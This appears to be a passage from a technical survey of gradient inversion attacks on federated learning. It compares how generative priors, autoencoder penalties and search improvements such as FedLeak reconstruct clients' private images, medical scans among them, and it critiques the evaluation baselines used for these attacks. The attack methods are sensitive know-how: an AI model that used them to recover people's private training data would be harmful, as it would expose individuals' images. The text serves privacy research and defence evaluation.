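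An attacker can recover the time only by a lucky guess if the gradient does not contain it, but a better search might succeed if the generator is at fault. The generator cannot be the whole explanation, because the pixel-space attack failed without one. Gradients do sometimes contain enough detail to reconstruct an image, since the pixel-space attack that Du and colleagues ran on small images recovered them almost exactly from a single training step. The clock photographs were larger and harder to search for, so the tests do not show whether the gradient lacked the time or the attacks failed to find it.

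### Attacks that search beyond the code

Guo and colleagues ran the noise experiment on an attack with a fixed generator. Attacks such as GIAS and GIFD also adjust the generator's weights or internal features. Proponents of generative attacks can reasonably argue that these adjustments make the result depend on the gradient again.

Guo and colleagues provide some support for this reply. They tested CI-Net, an attack that keeps a random code fixed and adjusts the generator's weights. It recovered images at the pixel level, and its results got worse with larger batches and higher resolutions. An attack that uses the gradient should get worse in these cases, because the gradient contains less information about each pixel.

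However, CI-Net worked only when the client's network used the sigmoid activation function. It failed with ReLU, tanh and several others. Guo and colleagues found that the inputs to these functions mostly lay between −2 and 2, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line. They suggest that this near-linearity makes the network easier to invert.

They conclude that attacks which adjust a generator's weights pose little threat because few current models use sigmoids, but that is too broad a conclusion to draw from one attack. Another such attack, GIAS, improved on pixel-space attacks against a ResNet-18 with ReLU activations. GIAS first finds a good code in a pretrained generator, while CI-Net starts from a random code.

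GIFD's large gain from searching the generator's features as well as its code also supports the reply. The label and the pretrained generator were the same with and without this extra search, and neither contained information about which photograph of the class the client had, so the gain must have come largely from using the gradient more fully. Some details in the final image may still come from the generator, which fills in whatever the gradient leaves undetermined.

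### Running the attack without the gradient

A prior-only baseline measures how well an attack does without the true gradient. The researcher gives the attack the same generator, label and number of attempts as the full attack, withholds the gradient, and scores the results against the same private images. The difference between this score and the full attack's score is what the gradient added.

Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, used a simple version of this baseline for chest X-rays. Their attack started from the average of many X-rays in a separate public dataset. This average image already had an SSIM of 0.37 with the private X-ray they used as an example, so a reconstruction that scored 0.37 would have gained nothing from the gradient. They defined a relative data leakage value:

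RDLV = (SSIM of the reconstruction − SSIM of the prior) / SSIM of the prior

A reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.74 would have an RDLV of (0.74 − 0.37) / 0.37 = 1. A negative RDLV means that the attack made the starting image worse. Of nine simulated clients that added noise to their updates, only the one that trained on a single image for a single step had a positive RDLV, and only until the noise became large. For the other clients, the average X-ray resembled the private images more closely than the reconstructions did.

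In later training rounds, the attack produced images that resembled real chest X-rays, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues could not find any of them in the training data. They concluded that such images are not a significant security breach.

A positive RDLV does not always mean a serious leak. In their experiments, reconstructions with an SSIM of about 0.5 were still unrecognizable, but they would have an RDLV of 0.35 if the prior's SSIM were 0.37. An average image is also a much weaker prior than a trained generator, so to test an attack like GIFD, a researcher would have to run the whole attack without the true gradient, as Guo and colleagues did for GGL, and score the results.

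### Swapping in another image's gradient

Noise lacks the structure of a real gradient, so it may steer the search into an unusual region and make the baseline look worse than it should. The researcher can avoid this by using the gradient of another image with the same label. If the attack then produces an equally close match to the original image, the reconstruction did not depend on anything specific to the original's gradient.

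This test needs no new attacks if the researcher already has several reconstructions. Comparing the reconstruction of image A with image B gives the score for an attack on B that used A's gradient. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) made this comparison for hand-drawn sketches in *Federated Art Chase*. The clients fine-tuned only the last layer of a pretrained image classifier. One client had five sketches: a line, a circle, a square, a triangle and a star. The server recovered the labels, started from a public sketch of each class and adjusted the pixels to match the gradient.

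The gradients matched almost perfectly, with the error falling from 10.86 to 0.016. But the images were standard versions of the five shapes. For example, the client's "triangle" was a single diagonal stroke, and the attack produced a proper triangle. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that the last layer's gradient depends on a sketch only through the features that reach that layer, and many different sketches of a class produce nearly the same gradient there.

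They compared the average scores with two baselines:

| What they compared with the private sketch | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Its reconstruction | 8.65 | 0.130 |
| Reconstructions of the other sketches | 8.24 | 0.055 |
| A blank canvas | 10.41 | 0.000 |

The attack scored worse than a blank canvas on PSNR. Most of each sketch is black, and a misplaced stroke counts as an error twice, once where the attack drew it and once where it should have been. But the reconstructions clearly beat both baselines on SSIM, and Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that the reconstructions contain some structure from the individual sketches.

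The SSIM comparison does not quite establish this, because each of the other sketches showed a different shape. Any ordinary circle would probably resemble the client's circle more than a star does, so the label alone could explain the difference. Comparing each reconstruction with other private sketches of the same shape would remove the label's effect.

Baselines are just as useful for attacks on labels. In another test, Perifanis and Pavlidis had the server estimate how many sketches of each of ten classes had contributed to an update. It was right for 87.5% of the sketches with one client and 75% with ten. The private sketches were spread almost evenly over eight of the ten classes, so a server that assumed equal numbers of all ten would have scored 80% in both cases, better than the attack did with ten clients. The server still learned something that the score doesn't measure, because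 with two or more clients it never assigned any sketches to the two absent classes.

### Picking the right image out of ten

An identification test checks whether a reconstruction is good enough to pick out the client's image from a set of candidates. Yin and colleagues introduced a version called image identifiability precision. It compares the internal features a network computes for each image, finds the candidate closest to the reconstruction, and counts how often that candidate is the original.

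Suppose the attacker's prior knowledge leaves ten equally likely candidates, such as ten photographs of owls. Without the gradient, the attacker picks the right one 10% of the time. If the attacker succeeds 90% of the time with the gradient, the gradient accounts for 80 percentage points of that success. An attack that returned the same typical owl every time would succeed about 10% of the time, even if the image looked realistic.

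*Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) defines leakage similarly, but as a ratio. In this example, the gradient makes the attacker 90 / 10 = 9 times as likely to succeed. Both the difference and the ratio depend on the best guess the attacker could have made before seeing the gradient. If one of the owls had a 50% chance of being the client's, the attacker could always choose it and be right half the time. If the gradient then raised the success rate to 90%, it would add only 40 percentage points, and the ratio would be 1.8.

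The candidates should have the same label as the client's image. If a researcher draws 256 images at random from ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes, about three quarters will each be the only image of their class, and an attacker could identify many of these from the label alone.

The 80 points also do not mean that the gradient would have been enough by itself. An attacker with the gradient but no prior might have failed completely, in which case the prior added 90 points. These two contributions overlap, so they do not add up to the total. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) found a similar dependence in attacks that reconstruct training data from a network's final weights. The prior was the range in which the attacker assumed the data lay, and the reconstructions quickly got worse when the researchers shifted the training data away from that range.

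### Testing for identity and private detail

A reconstruction can expose someone without matching their photograph pixel by pixel. *The Secret Revealer* (2019) gives the example of a face that has the right features but a different position, size or angle. The paper studies model inversion, which reconstructs images typical of a class, such as one person's face, from a trained model rather than from a gradient. It measures success by training a second classifier to recognize the people in the private data and checking whether that classifier identifies the reconstructed face correctly.

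This became the standard test for model inversion, but *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) found that it accepts many faces that do not look like the target. In one experiment, the second classifier identified 89% of failed reconstructions as the target, compared with less than 1% of photographs of random strangers. With another attack and classifier, the figures were 98% and 0%.

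Ho and colleagues explain that the attack searches for images that the original model assigns to the target. Some of these images are assigned to the target because of quirks in the model rather than because they show the person, and a second classifier trained on the same data for the same task tends to share those quirks. A simpler cause may be that a failed reconstruction can still have the target's gender or hair colour, while a random stranger often does not, but this could hardly explain the whole difference between 89% and 1%. Ho and colleagues propose using multimodal language models as judges instead, because these models were not trained on the same narrow task. Using these judges, they found that the standard test had high false-positive rates across 27 combinations of attacks, models and datasets.

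The same error could affect gradient inversion, where the attacker also optimizes an image against the client's network. *DiffMI* (2025), which attacks face recognition systems, reduces this risk. Its main score checks whether the reconstructed face matches other photographs of the same person, excluding the image the attack tried to match. *DiffMI* also repeats the check with different recognition networks to see whether the match depends on the network under attack.

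Scores based on general visual features are less suitable for this purpose. *DRAG* (2025) supplements the usual image scores with one that uses DINO, a pretrained vision network, to measure how similar two images are in content. This score can detect a resemblance that PSNR misses, but a generator may also score well by drawing the right kind of object without recovering the client's image.

Carletti and colleagues call for privacy-centred metrics. They argue that ordinary similarity scores often underestimate the risk from approximate reconstructions, and that existing metrics do not capture it fully. Similarity scores can also overestimate the risk, as with the unidentifiable portrait in *Beyond Gradients*.

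Researchers can also test whether an attack recovers a particular private fact. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attacks agents that learn to navigate from camera images. Besides image similarity, it reports the percentage of the agent's movements that the attacker inferred correctly. This score is easy to compare with chance because guessing would be right 25% of the time if an agent chose equally often among four movements.

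A similar test would work for the photographs of clocks. People could read the time from each reconstruction, and the researcher could compare their accuracy with their accuracy when the attack is run on the gradient of a different clock.

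## What happens when the attacker's data are few or unlike the client's?

Most attackers in the experiments so far had many images from the same dataset as the client's. A server that attacks real clients may have only a few thousand suitable images, or a large collection of images unlike the client's. A generator trained on too few images learns the client's distribution poorly. Training on unsuitable images can produce a generator that models a different distribution accurately.

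### A prior that needs fewer images

*GI-PIP* objects that GIAS and GGL rely on generators trained on an entire training set, but in federated learning the clients never share that set with the server. Its attack, also called GI-PIP, uses a smaller dataset to train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it.

Training minimizes the squared difference between each auxiliary image and its rebuilt version. The network becomes good at rebuilding the kinds of patches that occur in those images and remains bad at rebuilding others, such as patches of random noise. The attacker then adjusts the pixels of a candidate image, as in any pixel-space attack, but adds the penalty

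R_AS(x) = ‖A(x) − x‖²

where A(x) is the autoencoder's version of the candidate. AS stands for "anomaly score", because the method comes from anomaly detection, where a badly rebuilt image is a sign that something in it is unusual. Suppose a stray pixel in a dark patch has the value 0.9 and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 0.3. This pixel adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the penalty, whereas a normal pixel of 0.2 rebuilt as 0.22 adds only 0.0004. The search therefore darkens the stray pixel unless the gradient gives a strong reason to keep it bright. GI-PIP also uses the total variation penalty and cosine similarity, and it assumes that the attacker knows the labels.

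The quality of the reconstruction depends heavily on the weight of the new penalty. In a test on a 224×224 photograph of a dog, the outline was blurry without the penalty and the image was clear at a weight of 0.0001. At a much higher weight, the texture of a cage in the upper-right corner spread across the image and the dog disappeared. According to *GI-PIP*, the penalty repairs noisy regions with texture from neighbouring ones. Some of the fine detail in a successful reconstruction may therefore be plausible texture filled in by the penalty rather than detail recovered from the gradient.

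### How many images each attack needs

*GI-PIP* compares its attack with GIAS as the amount of auxiliary data grows from 3.8% to 96.2% of ImageNet. The client's model was an untrained ResNet-18, and each batch contained four 64×64-pixel images. With 3.8% of the data, GI-PIP reached 16.1 dB and was clearly better than GIAS. More data improved GI-PIP only slightly but helped GIAS a lot, and GIAS outperformed GI-PIP once the attacker had more than about 70% of ImageNet.

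The difference is probably due to what each prior has to do. An autoencoder penalty only has to detect implausible patches, and fur, grass and sky look much the same from one photograph to the next, whereas a generator has to produce whole images of a thousand kinds of object. A generator that can do this is more useful to the attacker, because it also encodes how the patches fit together.

Even 3.8% of ImageNet is about 50,000 photographs, and 70% is more than 900,000. A server operator might well have 50,000 ordinary photographs, but not 50,000 scans of a rare disease. The comparison does not cover an attacker with a few hundred images. The auxiliary images and the images under attack all came from ImageNet, so the comparison varied the number of auxiliary images but not how closely they resembled the client's.

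A generator trained on too few images can be worse than no generator. With a generator trained on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, GIAS reached 15.1 dB when attacking single photographs. The pixel-space attack by Geiping and colleagues, whose only prior is that images are smooth, reached 16.7 dB, with better SSIM and LPIPS scores. On CIFAR-10, where the generator learned from 10,000 images, GIAS scored slightly higher, 23.4 dB to 22.9 dB. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes of very small images, so fewer examples can cover it.

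These results apply to attackers who train their own generator. An attacker who downloads one benefits from the million images someone else trained it on, so the main question is whether those images resemble the client's.

### Animals, cats and trucks

*GI-PIP* also tests what happens as the private images become less like the auxiliary ones. The researchers trained both priors on about 5,000 images from five classes in CIFAR-10's test set (birds, cats, dogs, horses and deer), then attacked three kinds of image.

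| Images under attack | GIAS, PSNR (dB) | GI-PIP, PSNR (dB) | GIAS, LPIPS | GI-PIP, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same five classes, from CIFAR-10's training set | 16.44 | 18.62 | 0.406 | 0.342 |
| Persian cats from ImageNet | 13.34 | 16.88 | 0.506 | 0.421 |
| Trucks from CIFAR-10 | 9.43 | 13.12 | 0.733 | 0.512 |

GIAS lost 7.0 dB between the familiar animals and the trucks, which multiplied its mean squared error by five. GI-PIP lost 5.5 dB, which multiplied its error by about three and a half. *GI-PIP* concludes that its attack generalizes better than GAN-based attacks. The table supports this conclusion for GIAS, but GI-PIP's own losses are also large, and the paper doesn't compare it with GIFD, which works better on unfamiliar images than GIAS does.

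GIAS lost 3.1 dB on the Persian cats even though the auxiliary data included cats. The breed may matter less than the source of the images, since ImageNet's photographs come from a different collection and were resized. An attacker with "pictures of cats" may therefore have a weaker prior than that description suggests.

The table omits attacks without auxiliary data, so it does not directly show when the priors stop helping. Elsewhere, the paper gives a rough baseline: the attack by Geiping and colleagues, which uses no auxiliary data, averaged 15.3 dB on CIFAR-10 batches of four. If the truck test used the same batch size, and if trucks are about as hard to reconstruct as other CIFAR-10 images, both learned priors made the truck reconstructions worse.

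Jeon and colleagues ran a more extreme test, attacking 32×32 portraits with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles but no class of human faces. They also removed 95% of the gradient's entries. Searching only the generator's code failed completely. Adjusting the weights as well helped, but the PSNR stayed below what GIAS achieved with a generator that had learned faces. A search that started from an untrained generator also fell short of that level.

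### Why the wrong generator can be worse than none

A code search returns the wrong image if the generator cannot produce the client's, and it may not even return the closest available one.

Suppose the client's image has two pixels, with values 0.9 and 0.1, and the gradient contains three times the first pixel and the second pixel unchanged. The server then observes (2.7, 0.1). An attacker who adjusts the pixels directly can recover both values exactly.

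Without a generator, the attacker in this example reconstructs the client's image exactly. Suppose they now use a generator that was trained on plain grey images and can produce only pairs of equal pixels, (z, z). The closest it can get to the client's image is (0.5, 0.5), which has a PSNR of 8.0 dB. The attacker misses this image because they can compare only gradients. They instead choose z = 0.82, the code whose gradient (3z, z) is closest to the client's gradient (2.7, 0.1), and the resulting image (0.82, 0.82) has a PSNR of only 5.8 dB.

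The same false belief does much less damage as a penalty. If the attacker searches over pixels and adds 0.1 × (x₁ − x₂)² to the squared gradient distance, the best candidate is (0.892, 0.172), with a PSNR of 25.8 dB. A fixed generator rules out every image it cannot produce, but an informative gradient can outweigh a penalty. This is a likely reason GI-PIP held up better than GIAS on unfamiliar images. It may also help explain how Meng and colleagues recovered scenes with a diffusion model trained on portraits, since the gradient corrected the image at every step.

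GIAS is less rigid than a pure code search because its second stage changes the generator's weights. But that stage starts from the image the code search found. If the generator was trained only on animals, the starting point for a truck may be a horse in the truck's colours, which the attacker has to correct by adjusting millions of weights. Property 1 guarantees a close reconstruction only if the generator can come very close to the client's image, so it doesn't help here.

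The attacker may also fail to notice that the generator is wrong for this client, because a stuck search or noise added by the client could cause a poor gradient match too.

### Unfamiliar scenes, textures and styles

Du and colleagues tested milder mismatches. They gave the attacker ImageNet and chose private images from four other sources. Places had complicated backgrounds, Textures and Objects had patterns and objects distributed differently from ImageNet's, and Styles contained the same kinds of things in other artistic styles. They paired each private image with an ImageNet image that had a similar label.

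In every pair Du and colleagues show, the ImageNet image had a much lower LPIPS, meaning a closer reconstruction. For example, the attack did better on separate, transparent bubbles than on dense blue ones, and better on a photographed guitar than on a guitar in a painting or cartoon. A matching label was therefore not enough to ensure a close reconstruction. They conclude that researchers often overestimate the privacy risk for data unlike the generator's training data.

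Their examples illustrate the problem but don't measure its size, because they are individual pairs rather than averages. A dense pattern of blue bubbles might also be hard for any attack to reconstruct. Running a pixel-space attack on the same images would have separated the effect of the generator from the difficulty of the images.

Guo and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100 with an ImageNet generator may also have failed for more than one reason. They attribute the failure to the difference between the two datasets, but CIFAR-100 consists largely of animals, plants, vehicles and household objects, and ImageNet has many of those too. Mismatched labels may also have contributed. Their generator, BigGAN, takes one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as input, while the attacker learns one of CIFAR-100's 100 classes from the client's gradient. The attacker has to translate between the two lists, and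 some classes have no good equivalent. A wrong translation would make BigGAN generate the wrong kind of object, however realistic the image.

### GIFD on paintings and cartoons

Fang and colleagues designed GIFD partly for mismatched data. It also searches the generator's internal features. They argue that earlier GAN attacks retain too much of what the generator learned in pretraining, and so work poorly on images in other styles.

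They tested this on PACS, a dataset that shows the same categories in several styles. The attacker used a BigGAN trained on ImageNet for images of guitars, elephants and horses, and a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ portraits for faces. The table gives PSNR in decibels, and its "pixels" column shows the better of two pixel-space attacks, Geiping et al.'s and Yin et al.'s.

| Images under attack | Pixels | GGL | GIAS | GIFD |
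|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals, paintings | 18.3 | 12.8 | 17.3 | 19.3 |
| Objects and animals, photographs | 15.7 | 12.9 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| Objects and animals, cartoons | 15.9 | 11.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Faces, paintings | 16.3 | 14.3 | 18.5 | 19.9 |
| Faces, photographs | 18.6 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| Faces, cartoons | 15.0 | 12.4 | 15.4 | 17.4 |

GIFD scored highest in every row. GGL, which searches only the code, scored below the pixel-space attacks in every row, as we would expect from the two-pixel example. GIAS did worse than the pixel-space attacks on paintings of objects and animals, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the generator hurt the results there.

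The face results show most clearly how a mismatch reduces the value of a generator. GIAS beat the better pixel-space attack by 4.8 dB on FFHQ, but by 2.2 dB on painted faces and only 0.4 dB on cartoon faces. GIFD kept more of its lead, which fell from 6.0 dB on FFHQ to 3.6 dB on painted faces and 2.4 dB on cartoon faces. Each lead compares attacks on the same images, so differences in image difficulty cannot easily explain the decline.

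The results for objects and animals show a less clear pattern. GIFD did better on cartoons than on photographs, although Fang and colleagues write that GAN attacks perform best on photographs because these resemble the generator's training data. GIAS also had a larger lead over the pixel-space attacks on PACS cartoons (3.1 dB) than on ImageNet (0.4 dB). Each style had only 15 images, so a few pictures that were easy to reconstruct could produce these reversals.

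Fang and colleagues conclude that GIFD can "safely relax" the assumption that the generator's data and the client's have the same feature distribution. Fifteen images per style are too few to support this conclusion. Fang and colleagues also defined mismatched data as images with different features but the same labels, so the generator had been trained on images of elephants and only had to produce painted ones. The truck test in *GI-PIP* is harder, because its generator had not been trained on any images of trucks.

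The label mapping that Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) added to GIFD fills part of this gap by translating between CIFAR-100 labels and an ImageNet generator's classes. The mapping can pick the generator's most useful class, but it can't supply a missing one. A generator of dogs and furniture would still reconstruct a client's microscope slides poorly, unless the feature search could compensate for the missing classes.

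### Measuring the dependence on similar data

In their August 2025 survey, Carletti and colleagues found no systematic analysis of this dependence and listed the effect of distribution shift among the open challenges. Two months later, they tested GUIDE in two attack scenarios, but both took the surrogate and private images from the same dataset, so the tests do not show the effect of distribution shift.

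A systematic test would vary only how closely the auxiliary images match the client's, keeping the attack, the client's network and the number of auxiliary images fixed. It would also run an attack without auxiliary data on the same targets, to find the point where the prior starts to make the attack worse. The animal and truck experiment varies the match in steps but lacks this control. The PACS experiment includes it, but uses too few images, and its styles have no clear order.

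Such a test matters most for medical images, because an attacker would find it hard to collect matching scans. Overall similarity could be misleading for these images. Chest X-rays share much of their layout, which probably explains why the average of a public collection already resembled private X-rays in Hatamizadeh and colleagues' experiments. The sensitive part of a scan is often the small region where the patient differs from other people. An autoencoder trained mostly on healthy scans would reconstruct a tumour badly, so GI-PIP's penalty would steer the search towards images without the tumour, and the result could show a healthy patient despite having a high PSNR.

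## How far can attacks get without outside data?

An attacker who has no images like the client's can try to learn a prior from the updates, use an untrained network whose structure favours natural images, or rely on the gradient alone. Some attacks of each kind work well, but most need something else in place of outside data, such as many observed gradients, a particular kind of client network, or control over the model.

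### Learning a generator from the updates

Jeon and colleagues, who designed GIAS, also designed gradient inversion to meta-learn (GIML), an attack for a server with no pretrained generator. The server sees gradients from many clients over many rounds. If the clients have similar images, a generator that helps to match one gradient should also help to match the others.

The attacker collects the gradients, along with the version of the global model that each one came from, and starts with a generator that has random weights. They then repeat four steps:

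1. Pick several of the collected gradients at random.
2. For each one, keep the generator's weights fixed and search for the codes whose images best match the gradient.
3. Freeze the codes and adjust a copy of the weights for a few steps, to reduce the total mismatch over all the gradients picked.
4. Move the generator's weights w part of the way towards the adjusted weights w′, so that the new weights are (1 − β)w + βw′ for some β between 0 and 1.

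The search in step 2 includes a penalty on long codes, because a code search through an untrained generator easily diverges.

GIAS gives each image its own copy of the generator, while GIML uses one set of weights for all the images. A change to the weights that suits only one portrait may make the others worse, but one that makes the output more face-like helps with all of them, so the generator gradually learns what the clients' images have in common. The attacker then runs GIAS with the learned generator.

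Jeon and colleagues tested GIML on FFHQ portraits scaled down to 32×32 pixels. The attacker trained a DCGAN using gradients from 200 clients over four rounds, or 800 gradients if every client reported each time. The generator's images looked increasingly like faces as training went on. With this generator, GIAS outperformed the searches that used a CIFAR-10 generator or an untrained one.

"Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior" claims that GIML recovers data as well as a pretrained model does. The face test doesn't establish this, because it compares the learned generator with an unsuitable one and an untrained one, not with one pretrained on faces. Small portraits are also an easy case because they closely resemble each other. A few hundred gradients would probably teach a generator much less about ImageNet's thousand categories.

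Instead of outside data, this attacker needs many separate gradients from clients with similar images. An ordinary federated learning server receives these automatically. A server that sees only the sum of many clients' updates would have far fewer gradients, each from a much larger batch. The early gradients must also be informative enough to match without a good prior, or the generator has nothing to learn from. If the method works, a client's privacy depends partly on what other clients send, because their gradients train the generator that the server uses to attack every client.

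### Using an untrained network as the prior

The weights-only test by Jeon and colleagues showed that an untrained generator can favour natural images. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position, so changing one weight changes a pattern across the whole image. Producing random static, in which every pixel is independent of its neighbours, would require many coordinated changes to the weights, so the search tends to find smoother images first.

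CI-Net, a 2023 attack that adjusts the weights of an untrained generator, relies entirely on this effect. The attacker chooses a generator with more weights than the client's model. Unlike searching over a short code, adjusting these weights does not reduce the number of unknowns, and the only prior is the network's structure.

CI-Net worked only against networks with sigmoid activations, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the sigmoid being almost straight between −2 and 2. The gradient responds more simply to changes in the image when the activation function is straighter. Between inputs of 0 and 2, the sigmoid's slope falls by 58%, from 0.25 to about 0.10, while the slope of tanh falls by 93%, from 1 to 0.07. The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes zero.

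This explanation is plausible and easy to test further. Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, so a tanh network whose inputs stayed between −1 and 1 would be as close to linear as the sigmoid network was. If the explanation is right, CI-Net should work on it too. Smoothness alone can't explain why CI-Net worked with sigmoid, because tanh is also smooth and CI-Net failed with it.

The weights-only result from Jeon and colleagues shows that an untrained generator can improve an attack on a ReLU network by only 0.9 dB, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. Guo and colleagues advise clients to avoid sigmoids, but the server often designs the model, and a curious server could openly choose sigmoids without breaking the protocol.

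### An attack "without prior knowledge"

In *GI-SMN*, Qian, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe an attack that works "without prior knowledge", according to the subtitle. They object that other attacks rely on batch statistics, altered models or generators trained on the clients' own data. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server that searches the latent code of what they call a style migration network.

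That network is StyleGAN-XL, and Qian and colleagues used a version pretrained on ImageNet. They argue that its short code, 64 numbers for an image with 3,072 values, removes the need for additional prior knowledge. But a short code helps only if the generator can produce an image close to the client's, and it learned to do that from ImageNet's photographs. The attacker also has the true labels and uses three penalties on the image, including total variation. "Without prior knowledge" here means without private information about this client's dataset.

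How much the generator's training helped depends on the images under attack. Qian and colleagues tested 32×32 images against an untrained ResNet-18 and reported these PSNR values for batches of four:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | FFHQ faces | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels (Geiping and colleagues) | 17.4 | 18.5 | 17.3 |
| GIAS | 25.0 | 25.3 | 28.4 |
| GI-SMN | 29.4 | 29.1 | 31.8 |

TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the generator in the last column was trained on the same collection that the attacked images come from. This kind of pretrained prior requires the most of the attacker. The other two columns are better evidence for the claim, because an attacker who uses a general ImageNet model on faces needs only a public file.

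The accuracy is surprising, though, because Fang and colleagues got only 13.9 dB from a code-only search on 64×64 ImageNet images. Smaller images explain part of the gap, but 29 dB on faces from 64 numbers and a generator trained on ImageNet is still hard to reconcile with that result. Other researchers would need to repeat the test before anyone concludes that a general-purpose generator is this effective. The attack also weakened on larger images, with Qian and colleagues reporting PSNR generally above 30 dB up to 64×64 pixels and some confusion in the images at 128×128.

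### A better search for the same gradient

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) question whether attackers need a strong prior. Their attack, FedLeak, assumes an honest-but-curious server that knows the model, the update, and training settings such as the learning rate and batch size, but has no auxiliary data or batch statistics.

Fan and colleagues think reconstructions are noisy because the search fails to find the right image. The usual explanation is that many images match the same gradient. But a ResNet-10 for handwritten digits has about 4.9 million parameters, while a batch of 64 digits has about 50,000 pixels, so the attacker has about 97 equations for each unknown pixel. With that many equations, a true match is likely to be unique.

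Fan and colleagues support this with an experiment on a small ReLU network. An early pixel-space attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2, and restarting the search didn't help. Its images were so noisy that their PSNR was only 10 to 11 dB. Fan and colleagues then shifted every pixel of the real images up or down at random by 16/255. The noise was visible, but the gradient distance stayed below 0.1. The attack's images were therefore poor matches to the true gradient rather than alternative solutions.

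This is good evidence about single images, and it fits Chen and Liu's finding that a better starting image greatly improved a pixel-space attack. It is weaker evidence about batches, where different sets of images can produce the same average gradient, as in the toy case with (1, 3) and (5, 1). Fan and colleagues set that possibility aside in their analysis. Counting equations does not prove that only one set of images fits a gradient, since Zhu and Blaschko constructed twin data even for large networks.

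FedLeak changes the search in two ways. First, in each iteration, the attacker compares only the 50% of gradient entries that are largest for the current candidate. Fan and colleagues found that larger entries tend to respond more to changes in the image, with a correlation of about 0.74, while small entries mostly add noise to the search. Second, the attacker computes the direction of change at both the current candidate and a slightly shifted copy, then blends the two. This approximates a penalty on steep slopes, which makes the search more stable, without computing second derivatives.

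The attack still uses a prior, which combines total variation with a penalty on strong activations inside the client's network. The penalty is there because natural images tend to activate few neurons in a pretrained network. So when the clients start from a model pretrained on ImageNet, the model itself gives the server some knowledge of what photographs look like.

### How realistic are FedLeak's results?

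Fan and colleagues reviewed federated learning studies and software to choose their test conditions. They simulated 100 clients training an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-10, and attacked at six points between the start of training and round 10,000. The table gives PSNR in decibels when each client sends a single gradient. The ROG attack first recovers small versions of the images and then enlarges them.

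| Images | Batch size | GGL | ROG | FedLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet | 64 | 10.2 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 16 | 11.8 | 14.5 | 23.4 |
| Skin lesions | 64 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 22.2 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 16 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 18.4 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 64 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 16.1 |

FedLeak outperformed GGL and ROG by 4 to 11 dB, even though both use outside knowledge. The tests did not include GIAS or GIFD, which have usually done much better than GGL, so they don't rule out a benefit from a good generator. The medical results matter most because matching scans are the hardest auxiliary data to collect, and FedLeak doesn't need any.

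The attack was much weaker when clients trained for longer. On the tissue images, PSNR fell from 18.4 dB with one local step to 15.6 dB with four and 13.6 dB with twelve, which is one pass over a client's 200 images in batches of 16. In Fan and colleagues' test, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of the reconstructions showed the same content as the originals, compared with 0.35% for ROG. That is a serious leak for medical images, although the attack failed on most of them.

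Guo and colleagues were more reassuring about attacks that need no outside data. They consider these attacks the most practical kind but unsatisfactory in performance, and found that training for several local steps is a natural defence. On CIFAR-100, the pixel-space attack by Geiping and colleagues scored between 11.5 and 15.2 dB when the server could simulate the client's training exactly, and between 10.5 and 11.6 dB when it treated the whole update as one gradient. FedLeak shows that results from this older attack understated the risk from a single gradient. The two sets of results are closer for longer local training, and both depend on the server knowing the client's settings.

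The two groups also disagree about how the size of the client's network affects the attack. Guo and colleagues found that deeper networks resisted it better, and that a single image on a ResNet-50 was harder to recover than a batch of 64 on a ResNet-18. With FedLeak, going from a ResNet-10 to a ResNet-34 raised PSNR by 1.2 dB for batches of 32 and 1.9 dB for batches of 64. As Guo and colleagues point out, a larger network gives the attacker more equations but also a harder search, so the net effect may depend on the quality of the search. If so, defences that work by hindering the search could fail against a better search method.

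FedLeak also requires access to each client's individual update. Fan and colleagues tested it against secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined update. The reconstructions became much worse with two clients per round, and the attack failed with three. Secure aggregation added about 702 seconds of computation per client in each round, compared with 2.6 seconds for the training itself.

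### Calculating the image layer by layer

An attacker can sometimes avoid the search. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Eltaras, Malluhi et al., 2025) assumes a passive attacker who knows nothing about the data distribution, and a client network with convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones.

For a single image, the attacker first recovers the input to the first fully connected layer by dividing that layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient. They then work backwards through the convolutional layers. To pass an error term back through an activation function, they need the function's slope, which they can compute from the output they have just recovered. For ReLU, the slope is 1 where the output is positive and 0 elsewhere. Each entry of a convolutional layer's weight gradient then gives a linear equation for the layer's input.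 Earlier methods of this kind relied mainly on equations from the weights and needed invertible activation functions, which rules out ReLU.

Eltaras and colleagues extend the method to larger images and small batches, but its success depends on details such as the size and spacing of the convolutional filters, which determine the number of equations. Qian and colleagues note that such calculations cannot handle the pooling layers and skip connections of a ResNet, and that they accumulate errors from layer to layer. Like the method of Eltaras and colleagues, the peeling attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi needs no outside data but does need a suitable architecture, in which the input enters through a fully connected layer.

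### A malicious server that can check its answers

A server that alters the model can separate the images in a batch instead of guessing how they were mixed, but some attacks of this kind still use outside knowledge. Robbing the Fed, for example, inserts a layer that sorts images by a property such as brightness, and Guo and colleagues explain that the server has to know how that property is distributed. In their tests, the attack recovered 60 or 61 of the 64 images in a batch exactly.

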